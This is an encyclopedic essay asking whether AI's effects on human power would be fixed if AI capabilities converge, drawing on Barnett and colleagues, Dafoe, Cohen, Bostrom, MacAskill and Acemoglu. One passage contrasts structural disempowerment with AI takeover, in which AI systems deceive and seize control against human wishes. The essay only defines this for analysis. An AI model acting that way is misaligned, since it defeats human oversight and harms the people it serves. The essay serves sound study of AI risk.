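# Would AI's Effects on Human Power Be Fixed Even if Its Capabilities Are?

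## What it means for capabilities to converge while arrangements stay open

Capability convergence is the claim that roughly the same technological capabilities would emerge at roughly the same stage even if the developers or the course of history had been different. For artificial intelligence (AI), this implies that if today's leading companies had never existed, others would have built systems able to do much the same things. Even if AI that can do most human work is coming whoever builds it, it is a further claim that its effects on human influence over the economy and the state are also inevitable.

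That step leaves something out. Convergence concerns what machines will be able to do, while the conclusion concerns who holds power in a society that has the machines. The full argument needs two premises:

1. The same AI capabilities would arise in any realistic history.
2. Those capabilities fix how societies use, own and govern AI, and fix it in a way that costs people their influence.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend the premise about capabilities with little hedging. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company working to automate the whole economy, and they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley: barriers delay the water but do not change where it ends up. Most of their evidence concerns inventions that several people made independently. But in one sentence they extend the conclusion to "social structures", which they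 think must also emerge at given stages of development. They support this extension with much less evidence, mainly a comparison of Aztec and Spanish society in 1519, both of which had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax bureaucracies and standing armies. Elsewhere they accept that a society may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and deny only that it can forgo one that brings large and quick advantages. They expect full automation to bring abundance and longer lives, and they want it sooner.

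Critics can challenge either premise. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the Mechanize essay, rejects total determinism and argues that people can steer which technologies get developed. But a critic could accept everything Barnett and colleagues claim about inventions and still question whether the rest of their argument follows.

### Capability, deployment, ownership and governance

A capability is what a technology can do, regardless of how it is designed, who owns it or how it is used. For example, an AI system could read an application for disability benefit, with the medical records attached, and within seconds reach a decision as accurate as an experienced caseworker's. If two laboratories build such systems from different data and on different principles, they have reached the same capability as long as both systems judge files equally well.

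Deployment means who uses a capability, where, and for which tasks. A ministry could let the system decide every claim on its own, or have it sort the easy claims from the hard ones and leave the decisions to caseworkers. An advice charity could run the same system on claimants' behalf to find mistakes in refusals.

Ownership covers who holds the capability, who controls access to it and who receives the income. A private vendor might charge the ministry for each decision and keep the software to itself. The ministry might own the system outright, or the developer might publish it for anyone to download.

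Governance means the laws, institutions and agreements that bind owners and users. One country's law might give everyone whose claim is refused a hearing before a human official and require the ministry to publish its error rates, while another's might not address either.

The arrangements around a capability are its deployment, ownership and governance. Two countries could use identical software for welfare benefits under different arrangements. In one, the vendor's software determines who receives money, and no official can explain why. In the other, caseworkers keep the decision and claimants gain a capable advocate.

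The capability is still not neutral, because it changes which arrangements are possible and what each costs. In both countries the ministry could now dismiss most of its caseworkers, which it could not have done before, and in every budget someone must defend the expense of keeping them. The premise that capabilities fix arrangements means that these cost differences eventually determine which arrangement prevails.

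The historian Alex Roland distinguishes having a technology from using it by saying that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, takes up the image and points out that people act twice, once when they invent a technology and again when they adopt it. But the image leaves out competition. If a rival state or firm has already adopted a technology and grown stronger as a result, a decision not to adopt it may not last.

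### Structural disempowerment

Structural disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture that results from incentives and institutions and does not require AI to seize power. The idea draws heavily on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes the end state as people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The paper argues that institutions have served people largely because they depended on human work, and that AI removes this dependence.

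A benefits ministry, for example, might not replace retiring caseworkers, who could use discretion or refuse an order they thought wrong. Officials might then start asking an AI system how to redraft the eligibility rules. After some years, neither claimants nor ministers would be able to follow the rules without the system's help. Each step would have saved money, and nobody would have intended the outcome.

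Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two forms of human disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay well off but direct less and less of what happens. In the absolute form, they struggle to secure food and shelter even though the economy is rich. Rising living standards are therefore poor evidence that people are keeping their power.

In an AI takeover, AI systems act against human wishes to gain control, in most accounts abruptly and after a period of deception. Structural disempowerment, by contrast, can happen while every AI system does exactly what its user asked. It also differs from a seizure of power by a few people, such as a junta or a company's directors who use AI to rule without everyone else's consent. Some humans still hold power after a coup, but in the structural case even the nominal owners of the AI systems may lose it, because the systems work too fast and at too large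 a scale for them to oversee. The three also call for different remedies. An AI that reliably obeys its owner would prevent a takeover, would do nothing against a coup by that owner, and might speed up the structural process by making it safer to delegate.

Jedlička objects that scenarios of this kind are themselves technologically deterministic. He argues that their feedback loops only ever reinforce the danger and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas historians and sociologists would expect conflict, reversals and organised resistance. The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because whoever evades them benefits. But they also write that intervention is still possible, and they propose many measures. They claim only that disempowerment is the likely result if people merely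 follow their present incentives, which is harder to refute than the claim that AI capabilities make it certain.

### The arithmetic of the argument

Suppose that structural disempowerment requires the capability: without AI that can replace people across most kinds of work, institutions go on needing people. The probability of disempowerment is then a product:

P(disempowerment) = P(capability) × P(disempowerment given capability)

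The formula is exact under that one assumption. The general formula has another term, for disempowerment without the capability, which the assumption sets to zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that two people both put the probability of the capability at 0.95. One believes that capabilities largely determine arrangements, and gives disempowerment a probability of 0.8 once the capability exists. The other trusts institutions to adapt and gives it 0.2. Their overall probabilities of disempowerment are 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. If a historian then persuades both that the capability is certain to arrive in every realistic history, these become 0.80 and 0.20. Even perfect evidence of convergence raises the optimist's estimate by only one percentage point, and the two still disagree about what happens once the capability exists, because the evidence bears only on P(capability).

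Published forecasts often merge the chance that AI reaches the necessary capability with the chance of a bad outcome if it does. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put at 50% the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, an outcome worse than disempowerment alone. That 50% could combine a 100% chance of the capability with a 50% chance of extinction given the capability, or a 62.5% chance with an 80% chance. A forecaster with the first pair of numbers thinks the outcome depends entirely on the arrangements, while one with the second thinks the capability may well never come but extinction is likely if it does.

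The conditional factor also averages over all the ways the capability might arrive, whether quickly or slowly, in one company's hands or in many. Two histories can reach the same capability a decade apart, and the extra decade may make a big difference to what parliaments and unions manage to do beforehand.

People have a respectable reason for treating the two factors as one. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the belief that AI must transform society back to writers such as Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1983 Vinge asserted that a "singularity", a point at which technology outruns human affairs, was inevitable. Ten years later he added a human motive, arguing that there is so much to gain from superintelligent machines that people will stop at nothing to build them first. This is a claim about societies. If rivalry makes the capability certain,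 it may also determine how people use it, and both factors would then be high for the same reason. But a record of devices that two people invented independently can't establish this, because it isn't evidence about how rivalry affects institutions.

### Robust, contingent, open to choice

The word "inevitable" blurs the distinctions between three properties. An outcome is robust if it occurs in nearly all of a hundred realistic histories that branch off from the same year. It is contingent if it could turn out otherwise in at least some of them. It is open to choice if it is contingent and some identifiable person, group or coalition could change it on purpose.

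An outcome can have all three. Suppose that in 95 of the hundred histories the ministry lets the AI system decide claims alone, because that is cheapest, and in the other five a constitutional court insists on a human decision. Automated decisions are then robust, but a court could have stopped them in any of the 95. How often an outcome happens supports the claim that it would nearly always happen, but not the claim that nobody could have prevented it.

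Other outcomes could have been different, but no one could have chosen them. Between roughly 1400 and 1700, the long vowels of English shifted. "Name" once had a vowel like the one in "father", and "time" had one like that in "machine". Nothing required the change to go as it did (German "Name" keeps the old vowel), but no one could have directed it, because it came from millions of speakers each adjusting slightly to the people around them.

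A bank run lies between these cases. Jedlička cites it as the textbook self-fulfilling prophecy, in which depositors who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. The bank would have survived without that belief, so its failure is contingent. But no single depositor can prevent the failure, and one who leaves their money in may lose everything. Governments later found a way to largely prevent runs by introducing deposit insurance, which removes most of the reason to withdraw. Whether people can choose an outcome therefore depends partly on which institutions exist at the time, and people can build new ones.

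If two countries use the same benefits software but treat their claimants very differently, AI's capabilities do not fix the arrangements around it. To show that those arrangements are open, we must also show that a parliament, a firm or a union caused the difference, or could have.

### A short history of technological determinism

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology follows its own course, strongly shapes society, or both. A person can accept either claim without the other.

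In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas made the classic argument that capabilities converge, in a paper on whether inventions are inevitable. Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, describes their evidence, a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They concluded that what comes next depends more on the existing state of a culture than on individual genius. Ogburn wrote a few years later that if neither Newton nor Leibniz had lived, some other mathematician would have found the calculus. His best-known idea about society's response to inventions is "cultural lag", the delay with which institutions adjust to new machines. The term suggests that institutions will eventually adjust in a fixed way, only late, and critics called him a determinist. Godin thinks the charge needs qualifying, because by the mid-1940s Ogburn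 was treating inevitability and choice as the two ends of a continuum, and a technology's place on it as a matter of probability.

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) started from Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. He found two separate questions in it, whether technology develops in a fixed sequence and whether a given technology imposes a particular social order.

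He answered yes to the question about sequence, at least in rough outline. Inventions cluster, advances are mostly incremental, and scientists can predict in general terms what will become possible. He thought this was because people cannot build what they lack the knowledge for, or what their industries lack the skill and capital to make. He admitted that he knew of no empirical studies to support this.

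Heilbroner's answer about the social order was more divided. He thought a technology requires a certain kind of workforce and supervision. Steam power, for example, needed semi-skilled workers at one site, working the hours the machine ran. But the Soviet Union had much the same technical base as the capitalist countries and called itself socialist, so Marx would have been nearer the truth had he written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". Heilbroner wrote that nobody could tell whether the coming computer age would bring the capitalist or the commissar, though it would surely bring the technician and the bureaucrat. He called this position "soft determinism", a term he borrowed from William James. In the terms used above, he thought technology settles much of deployment inside the workplace but leaves ownership open.

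He closed by arguing that technology feels like an outside force in a particular period of history, when societies have released technical change but have only rudimentary means of guiding it. He thought the problem would last until they developed far more public control over technology than they then had. On this account, the effects of machines can be contingent even if nobody can control them for now.

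From the 1980s, many historians and sociologists asked what shapes technology. Pittinsky (2019), in *The Social Shaping of Technology (SST)*, traces the phrase "social shaping" to a 1985 collection whose editors accepted that technology's effects deserve study but thought the prior question of what shapes it had been neglected. In a later edition, *The social shaping of technology*, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) set out to show that social context affects technology at a fundamental level. The best-known case is the bicycle, which Pinch and Bijker (1984) studied in *The social construction of facts and artefacts*. As *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* summarises it, many different machines in the late nineteenth century had an equal claim to be called "the bicycle" before one of them took the name and riders abandoned the others. Wajcman (2002), in *Addressing technological change*,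 went further and argued that technology and society constitute each other, but conceded that most social theory still treated technology deterministically.

The bicycle's history shows that its design was contingent, but this is weaker evidence against capability convergence than it looks, because a capability is a matter of function and all the rival designs let a person travel by pedalling. Pinch and Bijker reply that social groups disagreed about what the machine was for, so even its function was open to interpretation. How much convergence one finds therefore depends on how finely one describes the outcomes being compared. The same holds for arrangements. States with bureaucracies have recurred across history far more often than states whose bureaucracies must give reasons for their refusals, and the second description is the one that matters to a claimant.

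### Three views

There are three views about what follows if AI capabilities converge. The first is that competition determines the arrangements too. Firms and states that keep people in charge, even when this puts them at a disadvantage, lose to those that do not, so the probability of disempowerment given capability is high in almost any history. The second is that the capabilities arrive anyway but institutions determine their effects, and this probability varies widely between countries. The third is that institutions have that power only while the economy and the state still need people, so the choice is real but temporary.

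Defenders of these views disagree about questions that evidence can help answer: whether the same capabilities would arise anyway, whether one technology has supported different owners, uses and rules, how strongly competition makes institutions alike, and who, if anyone, could choose a different arrangement and how.

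## The view that competition decides the arrangements too

A firm that keeps people in charge of work AI could do may have to charge more than its rivals. Its directors can keep that policy only as long as customers and investors accept it. People who think competition decides the arrangements apply the same reasoning to whole economies and states. They accept that people make choices, but argue that choices do not last if they weaken those who make them.

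No single author makes the whole case. Barnett and colleagues explain why employers would replace workers, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe explains how rivalry could make societies alike. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, writing about Marx long before modern AI, explains how technology could determine who owns what.

### Why employers would replace workers

Barnett and colleagues argue that each technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depends on ground lenses. Physical constraints limit what can come next, and economic incentives ensure that someone builds it. They say AI developers face a false choice between building agents that do whole jobs and building tools that help people do them. They expect AI to assist workers for a while, because it cannot yet do everything workers do, but argue that machines that fully replace workers will be far more competitive in the long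 run.

Their example is cleaning rooms. A vacuum cleaner makes a person faster, but every room still needs a person in it. With autonomous robots, a company could clean a thousand rooms at once without employing any cleaners. Suppose, with invented prices, that a cleaner is paid £120 a day and cleans ten rooms, or £12 a room. Better tools let her clean twenty, at £6 a room. A robot that costs £40 a day and cleans ten rooms costs £4 a room. Even with the better tools, she can match that only if her pay falls to £80 a day, or to £40 if the price of robots halves. Her employer may want to keep her, but will then lose contracts to firms that use robots instead.

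The same reasoning applies to countries. AI could raise productivity in almost every activity, so Barnett and colleagues expect any country that abstains from using it to fall far behind quickly. They do not treat restraint on nuclear power or human cloning as a counterexample, because nuclear power has close substitutes and cloning would take decades to bring an advantage. They think the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

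Even if all this is right, it mainly settles whether the robots are deployed. The thousand robots could belong to one multinational, to the city, or to the people whose rooms they clean. The cleaner loses her job in each case, but who owns the robots, and under what laws, determines whether she has an income afterwards or any say in what the robots do.

### From technologies to social structures

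Barnett and colleagues rely on a single sentence about social structures to cover ownership and governance. They think these structures "must emerge at given developmental stages" whatever a society's culture, because a problem often has only one efficient solution. If that is true of collecting taxes as well as smelting aluminium, societies at the same stage should end up with similar tax offices and similar smelters.

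Besides the likeness between Aztec and Spanish society, proponents of this view cite bureaucratic states that arose independently in several parts of the world. They compare these to the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as squid and octopuses, which separately evolved a lens, an iris and a retina. The analogy supports convergence of function but is not evidence about ownership, because an eye serves only the animal that has it, while a tax office can serve a king, a parliament or its own officials.

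The Aztec comparison is also weaker than it looks. On his way to the Aztec capital, Hernán Cortés passed through Tlaxcala, an independent state with much the same crops, tools and weapons as the Aztecs. He reported to his king that its government resembled those of Venice, Genoa and Pisa, because no single lord ruled it. So on each continent, monarchies and states run by councils of nobles existed at the same stage of technology.

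A defender could reply that in all of these states a small elite lived off the work of farmers who had little say. Described that broadly, the states did converge, and this similarity was arguably what mattered to the farmers. But the essay still doesn't explain why societies would find the efficient solution and keep it, especially when the people in charge would benefit more from another one.

### How rivalry could make societies alike

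Dafoe developed an explanation as an academic in the 2010s and described it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. By then he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind.

Dafoe treats technological determinism as several ideas. One is that people build political aims into the design of things, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards to help cavalry reach riots. Another is technological momentum, the inertia of a system that has already absorbed large investments. Once Americans had spread their cities out for the car, they could not easily create dense centres for pedestrians. He also describes the political theorist Langdon Winner's picture of societies adrift among the unintended consequences of their inventions.

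Each of these ideas explains how a technology can constrain people, but none implies that every history ends the same way. A different planner or an earlier investment could have produced a different result, which momentum would then have preserved. For arrangements to be robust, some process must pull different starting points towards the same end. Dafoe proposes military and economic competition as that process, and calls the theory military–economic adaptationism.

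In this theory, groups try out many ways of living, by which Dafoe means technologies together with the institutions and habits around them. On a small scale, they can do more or less as they like. But sustaining and spreading a way of living takes resources, and groups eventually compete for them. If one group uses a new technology in a way that makes it richer or stronger, the others must adopt something similar or lose resources to it. This is competitive selection, in which firms or states with less effective arrangements shrink, disappear or copy their rivals.

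Dafoe arranges such pressures in layers. Psychology and culture affect what people try locally, military and economic competition limits what can last among neighbouring societies, and above that the natural environment limits what can last at all. A society might defeat every rival and still ruin the land it lives on. Dafoe takes the old image of technology as a door that people are free to ignore and adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

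His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and does not plan its housing around the fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined greatly, though he thinks appeals to national security still influence governments. He also argued that selection can work through anticipation. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and watching them crash, and governments likewise reform before they lose a war. This makes the theory more plausible for peaceful times but harder to test because, as Dafoe conceded, one could equally say that an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness drives the reforms. A government that copies a rival out of fear may also be wrong about what made the rival strong.

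### The scale at which determinism holds

Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics are often both right, because they study different scales. Scholars who examine how a particular machine came about find people arguing, making mistakes and changing their minds, and conclude that the result was open. Those who compare civilisations over centuries find regular trends and conclude that something constrains how civilisations develop. Dafoe compares the dispute to one among scientists studying water. Some study the ripples that wind makes and others the splash of stones, and both groups dismiss a third who has noticed that the water rises and falls with the moon's position. The third is right about the tide, even before anyone can explain how the moon moves water.

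Determinism therefore fits large areas and long periods, while constructivism, which emphasises people's choices, fits small areas and short periods. This matters a great deal for human power because eight generations live their whole lives within an exception that lasts two centuries, even though it barely shows in a history of civilisation.

Dafoe's main example is such an exception. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, samurai were the highest class and the country largely isolated itself. The government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Lords and villagers kept matchlock guns throughout the period, so Dafoe goes too far in saying that Japan lost the technology. But Japanese weapons changed little while European ones improved.

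In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships to demand that Japan open to trade. He demonstrated his cannon and handed over white flags so that the Japanese could signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. When asked whether he would bring his ships when he returned for an answer, he said he would bring more. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, in which a new government ruling in the emperor's name set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. By the Second World War, Japan could fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

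Dafoe concludes that the Japanese had a real choice, but only for as long as stronger powers left them alone. Wiblin adds that the sea gave them that time, and that a people on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. Until Western steamships and artillery arrived, Japan had slack, meaning that its arrangements could survive even if they fell well short of the most competitive ones.

Foreign competition changed Japan's weapons and also helped to bring down its social order. The new government ended the samurai's privileges and conscripted commoners into a modern army. Competition did less to determine what replaced the old order. In 1881 Japanese leaders were still divided between a British model of parliamentary government and a Prussian one that left more power with the emperor. They settled on something close to the Prussian model, although the foreign fleets would have been just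 as dangerous either way. Japan is also a single case, which Dafoe chose because it is unusually clear. Elsewhere, he says, countries often copy powerful neighbours partly because they admire them, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of force.

Dafoe's British example is more relevant to ownership. He draws on Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical power, who described how Britain long relied on small local power stations. Hughes thought this suited British ideas of democracy because it left control with local communities. But the system was expensive, and the country eventually moved to a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, though Parliament had ordered the building of a grid in 1926. Competition required a large network because local stations were too expensive, but British governments could still change who owned it. A public board built the grid, and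 the state sold it to private shareholders in 1990.

### How technology could decide who owns what

Cohen offered a theory of ownership in his 1978 defence of Marx's theory of history. He starts from the "productive forces", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* (2022). These are tools, raw materials, and the strength, skill and knowledge of workers. They tend to grow throughout history, in that people need less and less labour to meet their basic needs. The "relations of production" are people's powers over the productive forces, or roughly who controls the tools and the labour. Cohen's central claim is that the level of the productive forces explains which relations of production a society has.

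This looks circular, because Marx also thought that property relations speed up or hold back technology. Cohen answers with functional explanation, which explains a thing by its effect. For example, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. On his account, property relations do affect technology, and a form of property exists at a given stage because it is the form that would promote the growth of productive power at that stage. When it starts to hold growth back, another replaces it.

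If Cohen is right, the form of ownership that made productive power grow fastest would tend to prevail in a fully automated economy, whatever people's political preferences. That could leave most people with no share in the machines.

The standard objection came from the social theorist Jon Elster, who argued that a property law does not come into existence just because it would help growth. Natural selection connects the benefit of hollow bones to birds having them, and Elster wanted to know what does the same for societies: which people, with which desires and beliefs, act in ways that bring about the useful form of property. Without that, he thought, Cohen had explained nothing. Cohen replied that Darwinians could already explain the hollow bones in the nineteenth century, and that genetics later improved an explanation that was already good. Roemer (1986), in *Analytical Marxism*, describes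 their disagreement as narrow. Both thought that historical change rests on the rational behaviour of individuals, but they disagreed about whether an event can be explained without understanding the mechanism behind it.

Elster's demand matters more for forecasts than for histories. A historian who finds the same pattern in many societies may reasonably trust it before knowing its cause. But nobody has yet observed an economy that can do without human workers, so a forecaster has to know what caused the pattern to judge whether it would continue in one.

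Competition is the obvious candidate, and Elster himself had no objection to explaining market behaviour by selection among firms. In *Analytical Marxism and Historical Materialism*, Alan Carling rebuilt Cohen's theory so that class struggle produces new systems of ownership and selection determines which of them survive. Science & Society's *Editorial Perspectives* (2006) calls this idea "Competitive Primacy". More productive social forms spread at the expense of less productive ones through trade, war, ideological struggle and the way people raise the next generation. According to *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, classical Marxist accounts instead had each social form give way to the next for internal reasons. Carling's account is close to Dafoe's in that people's conflicts produce a variety of social forms and rivalry removes the weaker ones.

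Two other contributions to this debate show where the theory might fail. Paul Wetherly, as summarised in Science & Society, argues that a form of ownership lasts only if suitable laws and a suitable state support it. The level of technology therefore cannot explain ownership unless something also explains why states provide that support. The historian Robert Brenner, in the collection Roemer edited, nearly reverses Cohen's order, arguing that the particular balance of power between classes changes property relations first and productive growth follows. If Brenner is right, a contingent struggle decides which forms of ownership compete, because selection can only work on arrangements that somebody has tried.

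### Whether the result is good, and how much people can steer it

People can agree that competition governs the outcome and still disagree about whether to welcome it. Barnett and colleagues welcome it, and hope that automation will end chronic pain as well as poverty. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to their Mechanize essay by a self-described technodeterminist, draws the opposite conclusion from similar premises. If the way people produce things shapes how they are governed, then removing human work from production should change government too, and probably for the worse. Rulers who live off oil or minerals already have less reason to treat their citizens well. Citizens whose work nobody needs would have to rely on the kindness of rulers, or on whatever power they had left. Barnett and colleagues don't answer this argument, because they describe how much an automated economy could produce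 without explaining why its owners would share the output.

They also differ over how far people can steer technology. Barnett and colleagues think people can do little beyond delaying it. Dafoe is sceptical of plans to redirect technology by developing safer inventions first, since this requires finding two workable paths and foreseeing where each leads. But he does not dismiss the idea. Engineers could have invented the seat belt before the car, and he sees AI safety research as a similar attempt. He also believes that in a crisis a great deal can depend on the ideas and character of a few people in the room, and gives this as one reason he joined DeepMind.

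The reply to the Mechanize essay goes further and argues that an outcome can be inevitable and still leave the most important things undecided. Its author thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire. But Canada and Australia gained independence gradually and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands of people. If "AI transforms the economy" leaves out as much as "the empire ends" does, someone could accept that the transformation is inevitable and still think nearly everything people care about is undecided.

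### What the view has to show

For this view to hold, competition must affect more than whether states adopt machines. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that states take up new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. That gives states a reason to have the machines, whoever owns them. Competition selects only on differences in performance, so if a public fund and a private company would run the same machines equally well, it favors neither.

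The most promising way to connect ownership with performance is through investment. Suppose that machines can build more machines without human labour, and that every £100 of machinery yields £50 of output a year. Ignoring wear and tear, an economy then grows at a rate equal to the share of output it reinvests, multiplied by 0.5:

growth rate = share reinvested × (output ÷ capital)

A country that reinvests 60% of its output grows by 30% a year. Its neighbour starts at the same size but pays more of its output to its citizens, so it reinvests only 40% and grows by 20%. After ten years the neighbour's economy is 45% as large as the first country's, and after fifty years it is less than 2% as large. If the larger country is also hostile, the smaller one may not be able to keep paying its citizens the larger share.

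This is the strongest form of selection on ownership that could support the view, but it has two limits. Spending on an owner's yachts slows growth as much as spending the same amount on a citizen's pension, so this selection favours thrift rather than concentrated ownership as such. And growth of 30% a year for fifty years would multiply output about 500,000 times. Land or energy would run short long before that, so selection would have to take effect before growth slowed.

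Supporters of this view also have to show that competition leaves little room for human control, because the resulting losses either compound or occur where even a small disadvantage is fatal. If human control reduces a country's output by a fixed 5% and does not affect its growth, its economy stays at 95% of its rival's size indefinitely, and states have survived far larger gaps. The outlook is much worse if human control slows growth every year, or if it delays military decisions in a war that machines fight faster than people can follow.

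## The view that capabilities arrive anyway but institutions decide their effects

A person can accept that AI capabilities will arrive no matter who builds them and still think that laws, owners and bargaining determine how AI affects people's influence.

### What the completion conjecture leaves open

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) states the premise about capabilities with unusual care. His technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A war that permanently ended science would not refute the conjecture, because it applies only if those efforts continue.

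Bostrom argues that neglect rarely holds back a capability for long. If nobody funds a line of research, scientists may reach the same capability by another route, or better instruments may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He admits that the conjecture could be false, because some technologies may be physically possible but too hard for anyone ever to develop.

The conjecture is weaker than capability convergence because it doesn't specify when capabilities will arrive. Bostrom allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen elsewhere, or inventions might arrive slowly without one. He adds that the results depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the legal and cultural frameworks around them, people's choices and chance. People may also obtain a capability and never use it.

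He also defines technology broadly enough to include institutions, and one of his examples is Robert's Rules of Order, a manual for running meetings. Under this definition, the conjecture implies that methods for keeping powerful AI under human control and methods for running a state without people will both arrive eventually, so it matters a great deal which come first.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom had already proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive. He thought it probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with great commercial potential, but possible to change how fast different technologies develop. Differential technological development means slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the others. Suppose that software for designing new viruses will arrive in 2035 and a way of making vaccines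 within days in 2040, leaving the world exposed for five years. Delaying the software by two years and bringing the vaccines forward by three would close the gap, even though both technologies would still arrive. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that *Differential technological development* quotes, that it also matters who develops a technology and in what context.

Such a policy requires people to foresee what technologies will do and to change their timing. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Dafoe is a co-author, and the conclusion fits his later view that such plans are difficult but not hopeless. Climate policy is a precedent, since governments have favoured low-emission technologies over the ones they replace.

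Changing the order of inventions does not by itself change who owns them or what the law requires. Software that checks benefit refusals might reach an advice charity before the ministry automates its decisions, but it would help claimants only if they had a right to appeal.

### Slavery and the contingency of values

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that values can be far more contingent than inventions. He judges this by asking how long the same thing would have taken to happen anyway. In *Will MacAskill*, an interview with the podcaster Patel, he discussed Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whom some people credit with saving a billion lives through better crops. MacAskill thinks others would have made similar advances soon afterwards, so Borlaug himself saved perhaps tens of millions. He said it is hard to find technologies since the Industrial Revolution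 that would not have appeared within decades anyway.

His explanation is that if only one society in a thousand grows, it eventually makes up almost the whole economy, so whatever makes societies grow will prevail. He believes good moral arguments also influence what people value, but only weakly. He also does not think technologies easily get stuck in an inferior form. He told Wiblin that he had found almost no plausible examples, and that even the QWERTY keyboard is not clearly worse than its best-known rival.

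His main historical case is the abolition of slavery. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining support. If Williams was right, abolitionists only hastened an end that was coming anyway.

MacAskill replies that slavery was still very profitable. When Britain ended it, the retail price of sugar rose by about half. Parliament also paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, equal to 40% of the Treasury's annual spending. For decades Britain used treaties and its navy to suppress other countries' slave trades, which would have been unnecessary if those trades had been dying out.

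Most historians accept this part of his case. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that research in the 1970s disproved Williams's claim about falling profits, though his claim about free-market ideology has held up better. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose work MacAskill relies on, told Wiblin that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

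Brown thinks the unlikely event was that an organised movement formed in the 1780s. The American Revolution had split the British political elite, and each side had begun to blame the other for slavery. Once a movement existed, he thinks, some law against slavery became far more likely. If so, the outcome was least certain before most people had noticed there was a choice to make.

Even if industrialisation did not cause abolition, it might have ended slavery later. In *Capital-Skill Complementarity and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation*, Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues (2017) argue that owners of machinery needed skilled workers, and gave up forced labour so that people would have a reason to acquire skills. They called the decline of coercion an "inevitable by-product" of this change. In the later version, *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labour Emancipation*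 (2025), they say more cautiously that industrial change "partly" drove the decline, and stress that overseers find it hard to force people to work carefully. The evidence comes from nineteenth-century Prussia, where serf emancipation went further in counties whose elites had owned more physical capital at the start.

Prussian serfs are an imperfect guide to Caribbean slaves, most of whom did field work that overseers could easily measure. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century despite mechanisation. Machines did not harvest most of the cotton in the American South until after the Second World War. Slaves had also worked as servants, soldiers and officials, and owners exploited many of them sexually. These uses of slaves did not depend on industry. Industrial countries have also returned to forced labour, which at its peak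 supplied about a quarter of Nazi Germany's workforce. Still, Brown told Wiblin that it is unsettled how the Industrial Revolution and abolition were connected.

Logos' *What We Owe the Past* accuses MacAskill of making a straw man of Williams and of treating morality and economics as separate causes. The criticism has some merit. Brown suggests that much of the abolition movement's support came from people rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves, and economic growth had enlarged that class. This makes abolition less accidental than it first appears, though not inevitable.

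Slavery was a matter of ownership and law, and Parliament ended it while the ships and sugar mills stayed the same. This example supports the institutional view because arrangements changed without a change in capability to cause it. But abolition spread around the world in a single wave, so there is no second, independent history to compare it with.

### Who gains from a new machine

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson apply a similar argument to wages in *Power and Progress* (2023). They think that when machines raise output, wages rise only if the machines also make an additional worker more valuable to an employer and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. They therefore reject what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that wages rise automatically with output.

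Average output per worker can rise even when an additional worker would add nothing. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a day, or ten each. The owner then installs machines that let 20 workers make 1,200 chairs a day, or 60 each. Output per worker has risen sixfold, but if a twenty-first worker would add nothing, the owner has no reason to hire one or to offer higher pay.

Medieval mills illustrate how power affects who benefits from a technology. In 1191 a dean named Herbert built a windmill at Bury St Edmunds. The abbot, whose own mills stood to lose business, was furious and ordered it torn down. Mills saved a lot of labour, but where lords and monasteries controlled them and made peasants pay to use them, much of the benefit went to the owners. Acemoglu and Johnson find a similar pattern in early industrial Britain, where wages lagged behind output for decades and working hours grew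 longer. Workers gained much more later in the nineteenth century, when new industries created jobs, unions won legal protection and more men could vote.

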